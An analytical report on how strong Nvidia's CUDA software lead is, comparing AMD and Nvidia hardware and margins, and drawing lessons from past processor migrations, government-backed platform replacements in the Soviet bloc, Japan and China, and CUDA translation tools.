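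Limited memory can also cause software problems. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight Nvidia B200s has 1,536 gigabytes, which is too little once users' data is added, while one with eight AMD MI355Xs has 2,304. On the B200, the model's layers had to be spread over several servers, and vLLM could not at first combine this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. For a time, the MI355X beat the B200 by a wide margin.

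Comparing Nvidia's chips with each other removes much of the software difference, but large performance gaps remain. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured about five times the performance per dollar on early samples of Nvidia's newest rack, compared with the earlier GB200 NVL72. Nvidia reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. The Kimi figure partly reflects software, because nobody had written the kernels the H200 needs for that model, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out.

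AMD's Helios rack, which competes with Nvidia's, links 72 of AMD's new MI455X chips. Each chip has 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for Nvidia's Rubin, and a slightly higher peak speed. Production has been slow, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD's signalling circuits are weak enough that up to 85% of GPU-to-switch links need extra chips to restore the signal, which adds more than 550 chips per rack. AMD also has to buy its switches from Broadcom, while Nvidia designs its own. OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to AMD.

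Nvidia has strong bargaining power with its suppliers. To match the memory speed of AMD's MI455X, it got memory makers to rework their newest product for Rubin to run about 40% faster than the version AMD uses. AMD, meanwhile, dropped a planned second tier of memory, which Shan and colleagues attribute to tight supply. *Deep|NVDA*, from the investment newsletter FUNDA (2026), lists Nvidia's strong position in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory in one unit, as a separate source of strength. When packaging capacity is scarce, a rival with excellent software may still have too few chips to sell. In China, supply works against Nvidia because export controls and government pressure keep its newest chips out.

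Buyers seldom choose a chip for a single reason. Microsoft dropped AMD after the 2023 MI300X and skipped the next two generations, which Shan and colleagues blame on both unreliable memory and poor software. After both improved, Microsoft said it would use the MI455X.

### Do profit margins measure the software lead?

Some investors use gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making products, to estimate Nvidia's software lead. FUNDA puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75% and AMD's at 57%, and concludes that "the 18-point gap is the CUDA moat." Both figures come from company filings made by March 2026.

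A seller's price is its cost divided by one minus its gross margin. Nvidia's 75% margin means it charges 4 times its cost, and AMD's 57% margin means it charges 2.33 times. If two chips cost the same to make, Nvidia's would sell for 72% more than AMD's. FUNDA interprets that premium as what buyers pay for CUDA.

The 18-point margin gap between Nvidia and AMD reflects much besides software. The figures cover whole companies, and AMD also sells processors for personal computers and chips for game consoles. FUNDA estimates that Nvidia's margin on the GPU chip itself is about 84%, and that its other products bring the company average down by nine points, half the size of the gap with AMD. Margins also vary by nine points among the other chip designers FUNDA covers, from 46% at MediaTek to 55% at Qualcomm, though none of them has anything like CUDA.

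Part of Nvidia's premium pays for better hardware, such as the links in its racks. AMD also has higher costs for the performance it delivers. The MI455X has by far the most silicon of any chip package on sale, yet its peak speed is only about 14% above Rubin's. Scarcity also raises Nvidia's margin, since a seller with more orders than chips can charge more without a software advantage.

The reported margin may also miss some of AMD's discounts. Shan and colleagues describe agreements that give OpenAI and Meta rights to AMD shares. The rights would be worth close to 105% of what the companies pay for the chips if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Nvidia's largest customers can bargain too. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly switch to TPUs.

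The margin is also an average across customers who benefit from Nvidia's software to very different degrees. In mid-August, the B200 had almost no advantage per dollar over the MI355X for a company serving DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a company serving GLM 5.3 quickly through SGLang, an Nvidia chip would have been the better choice even if the AMD chip were free. At most, the gap in margins shows that Nvidia has pricing power from several sources, including CUDA.

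### The balance for each kind of job

For a very large developer that serves its own models, chips, price and supply matter more than software. Google and Anthropic have shown that such a company can write the software it needs, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's orders suggest that others will buy AMD's chips when the hardware is good enough. It is still uncertain how well AMD's racks will work at that scale.

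A company that serves downloaded models through vLLM or SGLang depends much more on software. For models that fit on eight GPUs, most of the difference between AMD and Nvidia probably comes from software. That gap can shrink from enormous to negligible within a few months, but it reopens with the next model. For models of a trillion parameters or more, the links between chips account for a large part of Nvidia's advantage, at least until AMD's racks are widely available.

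Training is the least certain case. Google and Anthropic have trained models without CUDA, but neither company publishes what its software cost. SemiAnalysis found serious gaps in AMD's training software in 2024 tests, and says AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, later acknowledged them. AMD has since reported fine-tuning Llama 2 70B in 10.18 minutes, against 11.15 for Nvidia's GB200. But Tom's Hardware notes that AMD used four-bit numbers, while Nvidia's older result used eight-bit ones. A ten-minute job is also weak evidence of performance on thousands of chips, where communication and failures matter much more.

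For researchers and other small users, software probably accounts for most of Nvidia's hold, although no benchmark measures their working time. Their experiments often fit on a few GPUs, so a 72-GPU rack offers them little. They change their models often and cannot wait 26 days for someone to write the kernels. Some of the convenience they value comes from the chip, however, because GPUs, unlike TPUs, run oddly shaped models at nearly full speed.

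## How fast have computing platforms been replaced when companies led the change?

Makers of ordinary computers have several times faced a problem much like CUDA's, because a finished program contains instructions for only one family of processors. Intel's and AMD's processors use the x86 instruction set. Phones and a growing share of servers use one that the British company Arm licenses. To move a program from one to the other, its developers can recompile it, which means running the source code through a compiler for the new chip. If they won't, or have gone out of business, translation software can convert the finished program, which then usually runs more slowly.

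### Apple's two moves

In June 2005, Apple announced that Macs would move from PowerPC processors to Intel's, with the first Intel models due within a year and the changeover complete by the end of 2007 (Apple, 2005). It beat both dates, releasing the first Intel Macs in January 2006 and announcing the last models that August, 14 months after announcing the move. Apple had prepared in secret. According to The Mac Observer's *Yes, It's True*, Steve Jobs, then the chief executive, said Apple had compiled every release of Mac OS X for both kinds of processor.

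The work that Apple's switch to Intel processors required of other companies depended on how they had written their programs. MacRumors' *Macintosh Moving to Intel Processors* (2005) reported that scripts and Java programs needed no porting, that programs using Apple's newer programming interface needed a small change and a recompile, and that older ones would take weeks. Wolfram Research moved its mathematics program Mathematica in two hours by changing about 200 lines out of millions, with Apple's engineers there to help. Adobe took far longer and did not sell an Intel version of Photoshop until April 2007.

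A translator called Rosetta let Intel Macs run PowerPC programs by converting their instructions as they ran. Apple (2006) said that it could handle most Mac OS X programs. In Apple's demonstration, Photoshop took longer to load but then ran at about its usual speed. Independent benchmarks were slow to appear because the contract for Apple's $999 developer machine banned buyers from publishing them, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Intel Move... Early Details and Notes* (2005).

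Apple (2020) planned to move from Intel to its own Arm-based chips in two years. The move took three, ending when Apple replaced the last Intel model in June 2023. Apple's second translator, Rosetta 2, converts most of an Intel program before the first launch. Because Apple designed the chip, the operating system and the translator, it could add a chip mode that orders memory operations the way Intel's chips do, which saves the translator many extra instructions. In early Geekbench benchmarks, translated code ran at just under 80% of native speed on the M1, the first of these chips. On a single core, translated code was still faster than any Intel Mac then on sale.

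### Cloud servers move to Arm

Amazon can't order its cloud customers to leave x86. It began renting out servers with its own Arm chip, Graviton, in 2018 and still offers x86 servers. Arm, which profits from Graviton's success, repeats Amazon's claim that the chip gives 30–40% better performance for the price than comparable servers. Customers can recompile their own programs instead of using a translator, and Linux and most open-source server software already have Arm versions. According to Amazon's *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* (2025), Graviton supplied more than half of the processor capacity added to its cloud for the third year running. Graviton therefore took about five years after its launch to reach half of new capacity. Amazon also says that 98% of its thousand largest customers have benefited from Graviton, but that count includes customers that run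 only a small part of their work on it.

Estimates of Arm's share of the server processor market vary a good deal. Arm says it has more than 50% among the largest cloud companies (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). For all server processors, TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* puts Arm above 20% for the first time in 2026, while Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* cites Mercury Research's estimate of 13.2% for the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* gives a much higher figure because it measures revenue, most of which comes from AI systems. Many of these systems are Nvidia racks that pair GPUs with an Arm processor, so their buyers were choosing a GPU and got the Arm processor with it.

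Google's move to Arm is the best documented. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made its server programs run on Arm as well as x86. Google keeps billions of lines of code in one repository and builds its programs from source, so it did not need binary translation. Engineers first worked closely on a few programs that use a lot of computing, including the databases Spanner and Bigtable. The teams expected a huge job, and often almost nothing would build at first, but fixing a few shared libraries got many packages working at once. Most of the other faults were small, such as a test that required two floating-point numbers to match exactly, or a memory limit set for x86.

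The 50 largest users account for only about 60% of Google's computing, and the rest is spread over more than 100,000 packages. Google needed many of these to run on Arm too, because its scheduler can fill the machines efficiently only if enough jobs can run on either Arm or x86. Even meeting with each team would have been impractical, so Google automated the porting work.

Christopher and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to sort the 38,156 changes engineers made to the repository for the move. Build and configuration files accounted for 84% of them. Changes to the programs' own code made up 1% of the total and less than 4% of the roughly 700,000 lines involved. Only 74 changes dealt with assembly code or other instructions specific to x86. These counts don't measure effort, since a one-line configuration edit counts the same as a fix that required a long hunt for a timing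 bug.

A tool called Rosie generated 84% of the changes. A typical change added one line telling the build system to also produce an Arm version. Rosie ran the tests, asked the code's owners for approval and submitted the change. Another system, CHAMP, then moved jobs to Arm machines a few at a time and compared their crashes and error rates with those of the x86 copies. If a job did worse, CHAMP marked it as unfit for Arm, filed a bug report and tried again 30 days later. These tools raised the proportion of applications qualified for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6% among those that share one release system, and Google had to reverse fewer than 2% of the moves. About 5% of owners refused the change early on, but only 0.6% did later, and in the final phase Google approved the changes centrally.

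An AI agent, CogniPort, tries to fix failing builds and tests by reading the error log, editing the code and retrying until the test passes or it gives up. Google's engineers measured it by undoing 245 earlier repairs and asking it to redo them, and it succeeded on 30%. A December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) puts the rate at 73.5% with newer Gemini models. The true rate may be lower, because a faulty repair can still pass a test.

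By then Google had ported about 60,000 packages, twice as many as 14 months earlier. These packages account for around 75% of its server processor time, so about that share of the work could run on Arm, though not all of it necessarily does. Google also has the continuing cost of supporting two platforms. *Taming the Variants* (Azad, Chittappa and colleagues, 2026) calls testing all software on both costly and unnecessary, and describes a testing cycle that avoids much of the duplication.

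### Alpha, Itanium and Windows on Arm

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) launched its Alpha processor in 1992, and for much of the decade it was among the fastest in the world. Microsoft made a version of Windows NT for it, but many Windows programs existed only for x86. In 1996, DEC released FX!32, a free translator that let Alpha machines run x86 programs.

When a user first opened an x86 program, FX!32 emulated it, using an average of 45 Alpha instructions for each x86 instruction, and recorded which parts ran. It then translated those parts in the background, so later runs needed only 4.4. Calls to Windows went straight to native Alpha code, which greatly helped programs such as Excel that spent almost half their time in that code. DEC had to supply about 12,000 small connecting routines to make this work.

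Digital Semiconductor, DEC's chip business, set a target of 70% of native speed for its FX!32 translator. In DEC's tests on office programs, a 500 MHz Alpha running FX!32 was roughly as fast as a 200 MHz Pentium. Translation had cancelled out the Alpha's speed advantage, so anyone who mainly wanted to run Word could get the same speed from an ordinary PC. AnandTech found that most programs took three or four runs to become reasonably efficient and that Microsoft's FrontPage 98 would not install.

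DEC also depended on Microsoft. FX!32 relied on undocumented features of Windows NT, which a new version could change. Microsoft had also planned to support NT on MIPS and PowerPC processors but had given up on both, Tech Monitor recalled. Compaq, which bought DEC in 1998, ended its work on Windows for Alpha in 1999 and decided in 2001 to replace Alpha with Intel's Itanium.

Intel and Hewlett-Packard began developing Itanium in 1994, and the first chips went on sale in 2001. Itanium had a new instruction set for 64-bit programs, which can use far more memory than 32-bit ones. Existing x86 programs ran slowly on it, at first through special circuits on the chip and later through a software translator. In 2003 AMD released the Opteron, which added 64-bit instructions to x86 and still ran old programs at full speed, so companies could buy it immediately and recompile their software later. Intel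 adopted AMD's extension the next year. Itanium lasted until 2021, mainly in Hewlett-Packard's own high-end servers, where the company could retire its older processors and move its customers to Itanium.

Microsoft has been trying to bring Windows to Arm since 2012. The first version, Windows RT, could not run existing desktop programs, and a year later Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its Surface RT tablets. Microsoft added emulation for 32-bit x86 programs in 2017 and for 64-bit ones in 2021. It controls Windows, but other companies make most of the PCs, and they kept selling x86 models throughout. Mercury Research put Arm at 14.4% of PC processors in early 2026, according to Techzine, but SendTech Times reports that the figure includes Macs and Chromebooks. Windows PCs would therefore make up only part of that 14.4%, more than 13 years after the first attempt.

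### What predicts a fast move

| Move | Dates | How old programs ran | Who could order the move | Old platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs, PowerPC to Intel | 2005–2006 | Rosetta; Photoshop near its usual speed in Apple's demonstration | Apple | Withdrawn | Complete in 14 months |
| Macs, Intel to Arm | 2020–2023 | Rosetta 2; just under 80% of native speed | Apple | Withdrawn | Complete in 3 years |
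| Amazon's cloud, x86 to Arm | Since 2018 | Recompiled, so no translation loss | Each customer | Still offered | Half of new capacity after about 5 years |
| Google's servers, x86 to Arm | Continuing in 2026 | Recompiled, so no translation loss | Google | Kept in use | Ported code covers 75% of processor time |
| Windows, x86 to Alpha | 1993–1999 | FX!32; 500 MHz Alpha roughly equal to 200 MHz Pentium | Nobody | Still sold | Abandoned |
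| Servers, x86 to Itanium | 2001–2021 | Slow circuits, then a translator | Nobody | Still sold | Small market, then ended |
| Windows, x86 to Arm | Since 2012 | No desktop programs at first; emulation from 2017 | Nobody | Still sold | Less than 14.4% of PCs |

The best predictor of a fast replacement is a single owner who can order the move. Apple controlled the Mac's hardware and operating system, and Google could change its own code without asking the teams that wrote it. Itanium did best in the one place where a single company was in charge. But there are only seven cases, and Apple had nearly every advantage at once, so it's unclear how much each advantage contributed.

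Withdrawing the old platform also speeds up the switch. Once Apple announced an end date, developers knew where their customers would be in two years and could plan for it. This is the effect of expectations in Katz and Shapiro's model. Amazon had to persuade customers with lower prices and took much longer. A government may be able to both order a switch and keep the old platform out, as China's is trying to do.

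Translation helps with the long tail, meaning the many programs that nobody gets around to porting, but only if the new chip is fast enough to make up for the loss. A program's speed after the move, relative to before, is

h × e

where h is the new chip's native speed divided by the old chip's, and e is the share of native speed that the translator keeps. With Rosetta 2, e was about 0.79, so the new chip had to be about 27% faster for users not to notice a loss, and on a single core the M1 was. At FX!32's target of 0.7 it would have had to be 43% faster. DEC's measurements put the translated Alpha somewhere between a 200 MHz Pentium and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, so h × e was about 1 against the first and below 1 against the second.

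Good translation can even hold a platform back. IBM's OS/2 operating system could also run Windows programs, which gave developers little reason to write for OS/2 itself, according to MacRumors. Apple has dealt with this problem by retiring its translators once developers have had time to update their programs. It plans to phase out Rosetta 2 in 2027, according to Christopher and colleagues, who argue that translators must eventually be retired because they preserve outdated code.

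A hardware advantage makes switching worthwhile even without software translation. Google says its Axion Arm processor offers up to 65% better performance for the price than comparable cloud servers, and Amazon's 30–40% advantage is enough to attract many customers who didn't have to switch. A Chinese company that gives up Nvidia's newest chips for Huawei's gets no such advantage and would probably use more electricity.

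The last predictor is access to the source code. Google had the source code for all its own software, and much other software is easy to move because it is open source. Christopher and colleagues note that 98% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, build for RISC-V, an instruction set Debian has officially supported only since 2023. By contrast, only the company that owns a Windows program's code can recompile it. This predictor favours China's effort because PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang are all open source, although Nvidia's own libraries are mostly closed.

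### Where the comparison with accelerators fails

Most processor software is portable source code, and recompiling it for a new chip produces a version that is correct and usually fast enough. Engineers tune accelerator kernels to one chip, so a kernel recompiled for another chip may produce correct results but run at a small fraction of the possible speed. Google's experience is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to port kernels. The code that gave Christopher and colleagues the most trouble included fast vector routines, which process many numbers with one instruction and are the closest thing in ordinary software to accelerator kernels. The researchers doubt that an agent can write complex ones just by building, testing and repairing, because there are so many possible designs. These routines were a tiny part of Google's move, but kernels like them make up much of the work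 of leaving CUDA.

Incomplete software also does much more harm on AI chips than it did on Macs. A Mac user could tolerate a program running at 80% of its native speed, but AMD's MI355X was too slow for any commercial service when it first ran DeepSeek V4 Pro.

But AI depends on far fewer programs. Google had to consider more than 100,000 packages, while a company that serves a few large models needs little more than a framework, a serving engine, a communication library and kernels for the operators in those models. AMD fixed most of its V4 Pro problem in 26 days, which suggests that such a company could move one model in weeks or months with help from the chip maker's engineers, far faster than Apple switched the Mac over. However, each new AI model may need new kernels, whereas Wolfram had to port Mathematica to Intel only once.

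A researcher who writes unusual kernels is more like a 1990s Windows user whose favourite program existed only for x86. Nobody else will port the code, so if Nvidia's chips are still on sale, as they are outside China, the easiest choice is to buy another one.

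## What happened when governments tried to replace a foreign computing platform?

Governments have several times ordered a switch from foreign products, or kept them out, in mainframes, desktop software, databases and mobile networks. The results help show what China can expect from a campaign against CUDA.

### Mainframes in the Soviet bloc and Japan

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Rival Soviet ministries built machines that could not share programs, and a Western embargo blocked most imports. In 1966 Soviet economists proposed a single series of compatible computers. Some of the country's leading computer scientists wanted to base it on a Soviet design, but the planners decided to copy IBM's. In December 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies signed a treaty to develop the series together. They called it ES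 EVM, from the Russian for "Unified System of Electronic Computing Machines".

The main attraction of the ES machines was that they could run IBM software. They executed the same instructions as System/360, so IBM programs needed little change, and engineers in the Soviet bloc adapted and renamed IBM's operating systems. Factories built more than 15,000 ES machines but only 355 of the BESM-6, a fast Soviet design from 1968 that had no comparable software library.

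The first ES machines reached users around 1972, eight years after IBM announced System/360 and two years after it introduced the successor, System/370. The bloc's versions of System/370 came in the late 1970s, also seven or eight years late. The gap hardly closed because engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had released it, and then they needed years to reproduce its circuits and disk drives. Customers could do little about poor reliability, since planners decided who got which machine. Once Western computers became freely available around 1990, the ES line lost most of its market.

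Fujitsu and Hitachi also built mainframes that could run IBM's software, with support from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). But their customers could buy from IBM instead, so the Japanese machines had to be fast and reliable, and by the early 1980s they competed with IBM's in Japan and abroad. The companies still depended on IBM's software, and in 1988 arbitrators set Fujitsu's total bill to IBM at more than $800 million.

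In 1982 MITI tried to stop following IBM altogether. Its ten-year Fifth Generation project aimed to build a new kind of computer, with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from facts and rules. The government spent more than 50 billion yen. By 1992 researchers from the main Japanese computer makers had built working machines, an operating system and a programming language, KL1. But companies had no KL1 programs and no reason to write any, and ordinary workstations had become so fast that special hardware for logic programs was no longer worthwhile. MITI offered the software to anyone for free, and a follow-up project then wrote a compiler that turned KL1 into C so that the language could run on other computers.

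### China's desktops, databases and mobile networks

China's first attempts to replace Windows cost little because they started from free software. The Chinese Academy of Sciences released Red Flag Linux in 1999. The National University of Defense Technology began Kylin in 2001 for the military and government offices, basing it first on the open-source system FreeBSD and later on Linux. Neither could run ordinary Windows programs, and a pirated copy of Windows cost a home user almost nothing. The company behind Red Flag went into liquidation in 2014, although the name was later revived.

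Kylin lasted because the state needed it. The government barred Windows 8 from its purchases in 2014, and in 2019 it began a larger programme to replace foreign software in public offices. By then Kylin's commercial version worked with about 4,000 software and hardware products, enough for office work but few after 18 years. Another Linux system, UOS, followed in 2020 and also runs on several Chinese processor designs. Most private users in China have stayed with Windows.

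In China, a company, Alibaba, began replacing American database systems. Its shopping site Taobao ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, a combination Chinese engineers call IOE. Taobao's traffic was growing so fast that the bills would have become unmanageable, so from 2008 Alibaba's engineers moved the site to cheap standard servers and the open-source database MySQL. They switched off the last IBM machine in 2013. They also wrote their own database, OceanBase, which in 2019 took first place from Oracle in TPC-C, a standard test of transaction processing, though it ran on a very large cluster of servers.

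The Chinese government joined the effort after Alibaba had shown that "de-IOE" was possible. In 2014 the banking regulator required banks to make 75% of their computer systems "secure and controllable" by 2019. It suspended the rule within months, after American and European business groups protested. Banks moved more slowly than Alibaba, partly because an error in an account balance is much worse than a shopping page that fails to load. Many large banks were still running their core accounts on IBM mainframes in the early 2020s.

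In mobile telephony, the Chinese state chose both the technology and the operator that would use it. Datang, a state-owned equipment maker, developed TD-SCDMA with Siemens as a Chinese alternative to the Western third-generation (3G) standards, and the International Telecommunication Union accepted it in 2000. China then withheld all 3G licences until TD-SCDMA equipment was ready. In January 2009 it assigned TD-SCDMA to the strongest operator, China Mobile, and the foreign standards to the two weaker operators.

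China Mobile had to build the TD-SCDMA network, subsidise the phones and pay chip makers to develop parts for them. Chinese press estimates put its spending at close to 200 billion yuan. It had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013. But Apple did not make an iPhone for TD-SCDMA until the end of that year, and more than ten million China Mobile customers preferred to use iPhones on its slow 2G network. Foreign operators ran trials but bought almost nothing. China did better with 4G because it put its version, TD-LTE, into the common international standard. Foreign chip makers supported it alongside the other version, and operators in Japan, India and the United States used it.

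### HarmonyOS

Huawei's phone operating system, HarmonyOS, is the closest precedent for a Chinese alternative to CUDA, because American sanctions forced Huawei to build both.

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. Huawei could keep using Android's open-source code, but it lost Google's app store, Google Maps and the background services that many apps rely on for functions such as notifications. Customers abroad noticed the loss, but those in China hardly did, because Google's services had long been unavailable there and phones came with local app stores. In 2020 further US rules cut Huawei off from the manufacturer of its phone chips, and its shipments fell from about 240 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021.

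Huawei began working on its own kernel, the core of an operating system, in 2016, according to *Huawei honors over 70,000 employees, partners* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. It replaced Android in stages with HarmonyOS, which first appeared on televisions in August 2019. The phone version followed in June 2021 and still contained Android code, so users could upgrade and keep their existing apps. Huawei also gave the basic code to a Chinese foundation as an open-source project, OpenHarmony, which other companies use in appliances and industrial equipment.

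As with OS/2, this compatibility gave developers no reason to write for HarmonyOS itself, because their Android apps already worked. Huawei ended the compatibility in October 2024 with HarmonyOS 5, which contains no Android or Linux code and doesn't run Android apps directly. From 2025 it moved its phones, tablets, computers and other devices to the new system, and developers who wanted to keep their Huawei customers had to write new versions of their apps.

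HarmonyOS has grown quickly since then. Huawei counted 66 million devices in June 2026 (Yicai Global, *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS Exceed 66 Million*). The system passed 100 million phones, tablets and computers in November, about 25 months after the launch (Xinhua, *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices*, 2026). Huawei also claims 12 million registered developers and 460,000 apps and services.

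The app figures are harder to interpret than the device figures. TechNode's *Huawei unveils HarmonyOS 6 beta at HDC 2025* (2025) reported that over 9,000 apps had joined by June 2025. A year later, Shenzhen Government Online (2026) reported more than 400,000 apps and services, but only some 23,000 had full native versions. In late August Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, put the number of native apps at over 100,000, according to 叶 (2026), in *华为徐直军：鸿蒙终端设备将突破1亿*. Developers can hardly have written 77,000 apps in eleven weeks, so Huawei probably changed what it counts. Even if 100,000 are native, about three quarters of the total are not. Many of those are light services that open without installation, and users can also run some Android apps in a separate container program.

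How much a missing app matters depends on who uses it. Xu says that users are, on average, more satisfied with the most popular apps, such as the video app Douyin, than they were before HarmonyOS 5. That improvement took a lot of work. WeChat, which Chinese people use for messages, payments and much else, went through more than 20 major versions and over 300 smaller ones on HarmonyOS, according to Yicai Global's *Over 1.48 Billion IoT Devices Are Running on Huawei’s HarmonyOS* (2026). Its owner, Tencent, had the resources to do this, but a small foreign company with a few thousand Huawei users would not try.

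Huawei says it has spent more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, on HarmonyOS and its ecosystem. Ma reports that in December 2026 the company honoured 61,987 of its own staff and 9,356 contractors for contributing to it. The spending comes to nearly 1,000 yuan for each of the 103 million devices HarmonyOS had reached by then, although some of the money went into the 1.48 billion connected appliances and other devices that Huawei also counts as part of the ecosystem.

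Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) independently measures HarmonyOS's share of phone sales in mainland China. That share was 17% in the third quarter of 2024, just before Huawei dropped the Android code. It stayed between 16% and 19% for the next six quarters, then rose to 24% in the second quarter of 2026 and was 22% in the third, ahead of Apple's 18%. Huawei therefore lost almost no customers by breaking with Android, even though many apps were missing at first.

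The later rise probably had more to do with phones than with the operating system. A memory shortage pushed up prices in 2026, and Counterpoint Research thinks Huawei suffered less because it buys more of its components from Chinese suppliers. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) found that Huawei's shipments in China grew 17.3% in the third quarter while the market shrank 15.4% to 57.9 million phones. Huawei's 22% share was about 13 million phones. Its own total grew by 37 million devices between mid-June and early December, so at that quarterly rate, roughly a third of the increase must have come from tablets, computers and upgrades of phones people already owned.

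IT之家's *徐直军：鸿蒙生态今年突破一亿用户的规模临界点，进入增长新阶段* (2026) reports Xu's view that one million users are enough to test a system's foundations and ten million to find its faults quickly, but that developers can earn a living from it only at 100 million. This claim about network effects is convenient for Huawei, which reached 100 million users that year. It is also hard to reconcile with Katz and Shapiro's assumption that each extra user adds less value than the one before, because a threshold means that the users who take a platform past it matter most to developers.

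Few phones outside China run HarmonyOS. It has 5% of worldwide phone sales, and Counterpoint Research records no share in the United States or India. China buys a little over a fifth of the world's phones, so HarmonyOS's 22% share there accounts for nearly the whole 5%. Huawei's phones in other countries still mostly run EMUI, its version of Android (Szutiak, *Huawei porzuci kultowy system?*, 2026). In August Xu announced plans for pilot projects abroad (PhoneArena, *iOS 27 and Android 17 may finally face meaningful competition*, 2026). He has called overseas success and AI the two hard tests that HarmonyOS still has to pass.

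### What the cases have in common

| Replacement | Could users still get the foreign product? | Interface | Use at home | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES EVM | Rarely | Copied from IBM | More than 15,000 machines | Soviet allies |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | New | Researchers | Almost none |
| Red Flag and Kylin | Yes, except in some public offices | Open source | Mainly government | Almost none |
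| Alibaba's de-IOE | Yes | Open source | Alibaba, then some banks | Little |
| TD-SCDMA | Yes, from rival operators | New | About 190 million customers in five years | Trials |
| HarmonyOS 2 to 4 | Yes, from rival phone makers | Android | Huawei's Chinese customers | Little |
| HarmonyOS 5 to 7 | Yes, from rival phone makers | New | 103 million devices | Pilots planned |

Platforms with guaranteed demand gained users quickly. Planners guaranteed demand for ES EVM, and the state did so for TD-SCDMA by choosing China Mobile to run the network. For HarmonyOS, demand was guaranteed mainly by Huawei, because its phones came with the system. China also gave buyers 500 yuan toward phones under 6,000 yuan. YugaTech reported that Counterpoint expected this subsidy to help HarmonyOS, though it was not limited to Huawei's phones. The Fifth Generation had a generous budget but no guaranteed buyers, and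 it ended with almost no users.

Alibaba's new database improved once demanding people had to use it every day, and the engineers who wrote it also had to answer for it when Taobao failed. Soviet institutes depended on their ES machines just as much, but the machines stayed unreliable. The difference seems to be whether the maker suffers when its product fails. Soviet factories were paid for the machines they delivered, whereas Huawei would have lost customers to Xiaomi or Apple if WeChat had kept crashing, and Fujitsu would have lost customers to IBM if its computers had kept failing. Having users who cannot leave therefore helps a new platform's sales but may harm its quality.

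In every case, copying an interface made existing software available at once, but the copier could then fall behind, as the ES machines show most clearly. Fujitsu did keep up with IBM in hardware, but it paid for the software. Alibaba had neither problem, because nobody could withdraw MySQL or charge for it. Huawei kept Android's interface in HarmonyOS for three years to hold on to its customers, then dropped it when it thought it had enough of them to make developers follow. It could do this because it controlled the phones, the operating system and the app store, much as Apple controls the Mac.

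Few of these efforts succeeded abroad, and the exceptions, Japanese mainframes and TD-LTE, both worked with what foreign customers already had. Success abroad is rare because a government can guarantee demand only at home. Foreign buyers compare the new platform with the old one on its merits and count the missing software against it.

China's AI chip effort resembles several of these cases. Like Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek employ engineers who can repair the software themselves, and their services compete with rivals that use Nvidia. Beijing's pressure on them to buy domestic chips gives Huawei guaranteed demand. They can punish Huawei for bad software only if they can buy chips elsewhere. Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese chip makers offer some alternatives, but while chips are scarce, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, even to customers who dislike its CANN software.

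## Can programs written for CUDA be translated to run on other chips?

ES EVM and early versions of HarmonyOS gained ready-made software by copying a foreign interface. A chip maker could try the same with CUDA. If existing CUDA programs ran well on its chips, most of the one-off cost of leaving Nvidia would disappear. Since 2008, Nvidia's rivals have tried to get developers to write in a shared language, to convert CUDA source code, and to run CUDA programs unchanged.

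| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCL | Kernels rewritten in a dialect of C | Machine code for any chip whose maker supplies an OpenCL compiler |
| SYCL | Programs rewritten in C++, by hand or with a conversion tool | Machine code, mainly for Intel's GPUs |
| HIP | CUDA source code | Nearly identical source code, then AMD machine code |
| MUSIFY | CUDA source code | Nearly identical source code for Moore Threads' GPUs |
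| SCALE | Unchanged CUDA source code | AMD machine code |
| ZLUDA | A finished CUDA program | AMD machine code, produced while the program runs |

### A common open language

OpenCL began at Apple, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, published the first version in December 2008. A developer writes a kernel in a dialect of C and ships its source code inside the program. When the program runs, it looks up which chips the computer has, passes the source to the compiler in the chip maker's driver, and queues the compiled kernel.

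OpenCL failed to displace CUDA partly because it was more awkward to use, even though a carefully written OpenCL kernel could run about as fast as a CUDA one on Nvidia's own GPUs. Launching a kernel took dozens of lines of setup, compared with one line in CUDA, and for years developers could not write OpenCL kernels in C++. OpenCL programs were portable, but developers still had to tune each kernel for every chip to make it fast.

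OpenCL's backers had mixed motives too. Nvidia had little reason to improve a standard that made it easier for customers to leave, and it did not support anything newer than version 1.2 until 2021. Apple told developers in 2018 to stop using OpenCL. Nvidia could add a new hardware feature to CUDA as soon as the chip was ready, while Khronos, the group that maintains OpenCL, needed rival companies to agree.

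Libraries are probably the main reason AI developers chose CUDA over OpenCL. Nvidia released cuDNN, its deep learning library, in 2014, and nobody paid for an equally good OpenCL library, since most of the benefit would have gone to other chipmakers. OpenCL is still used in 2026, on phones for example, but hardly anyone trains AI models with it.

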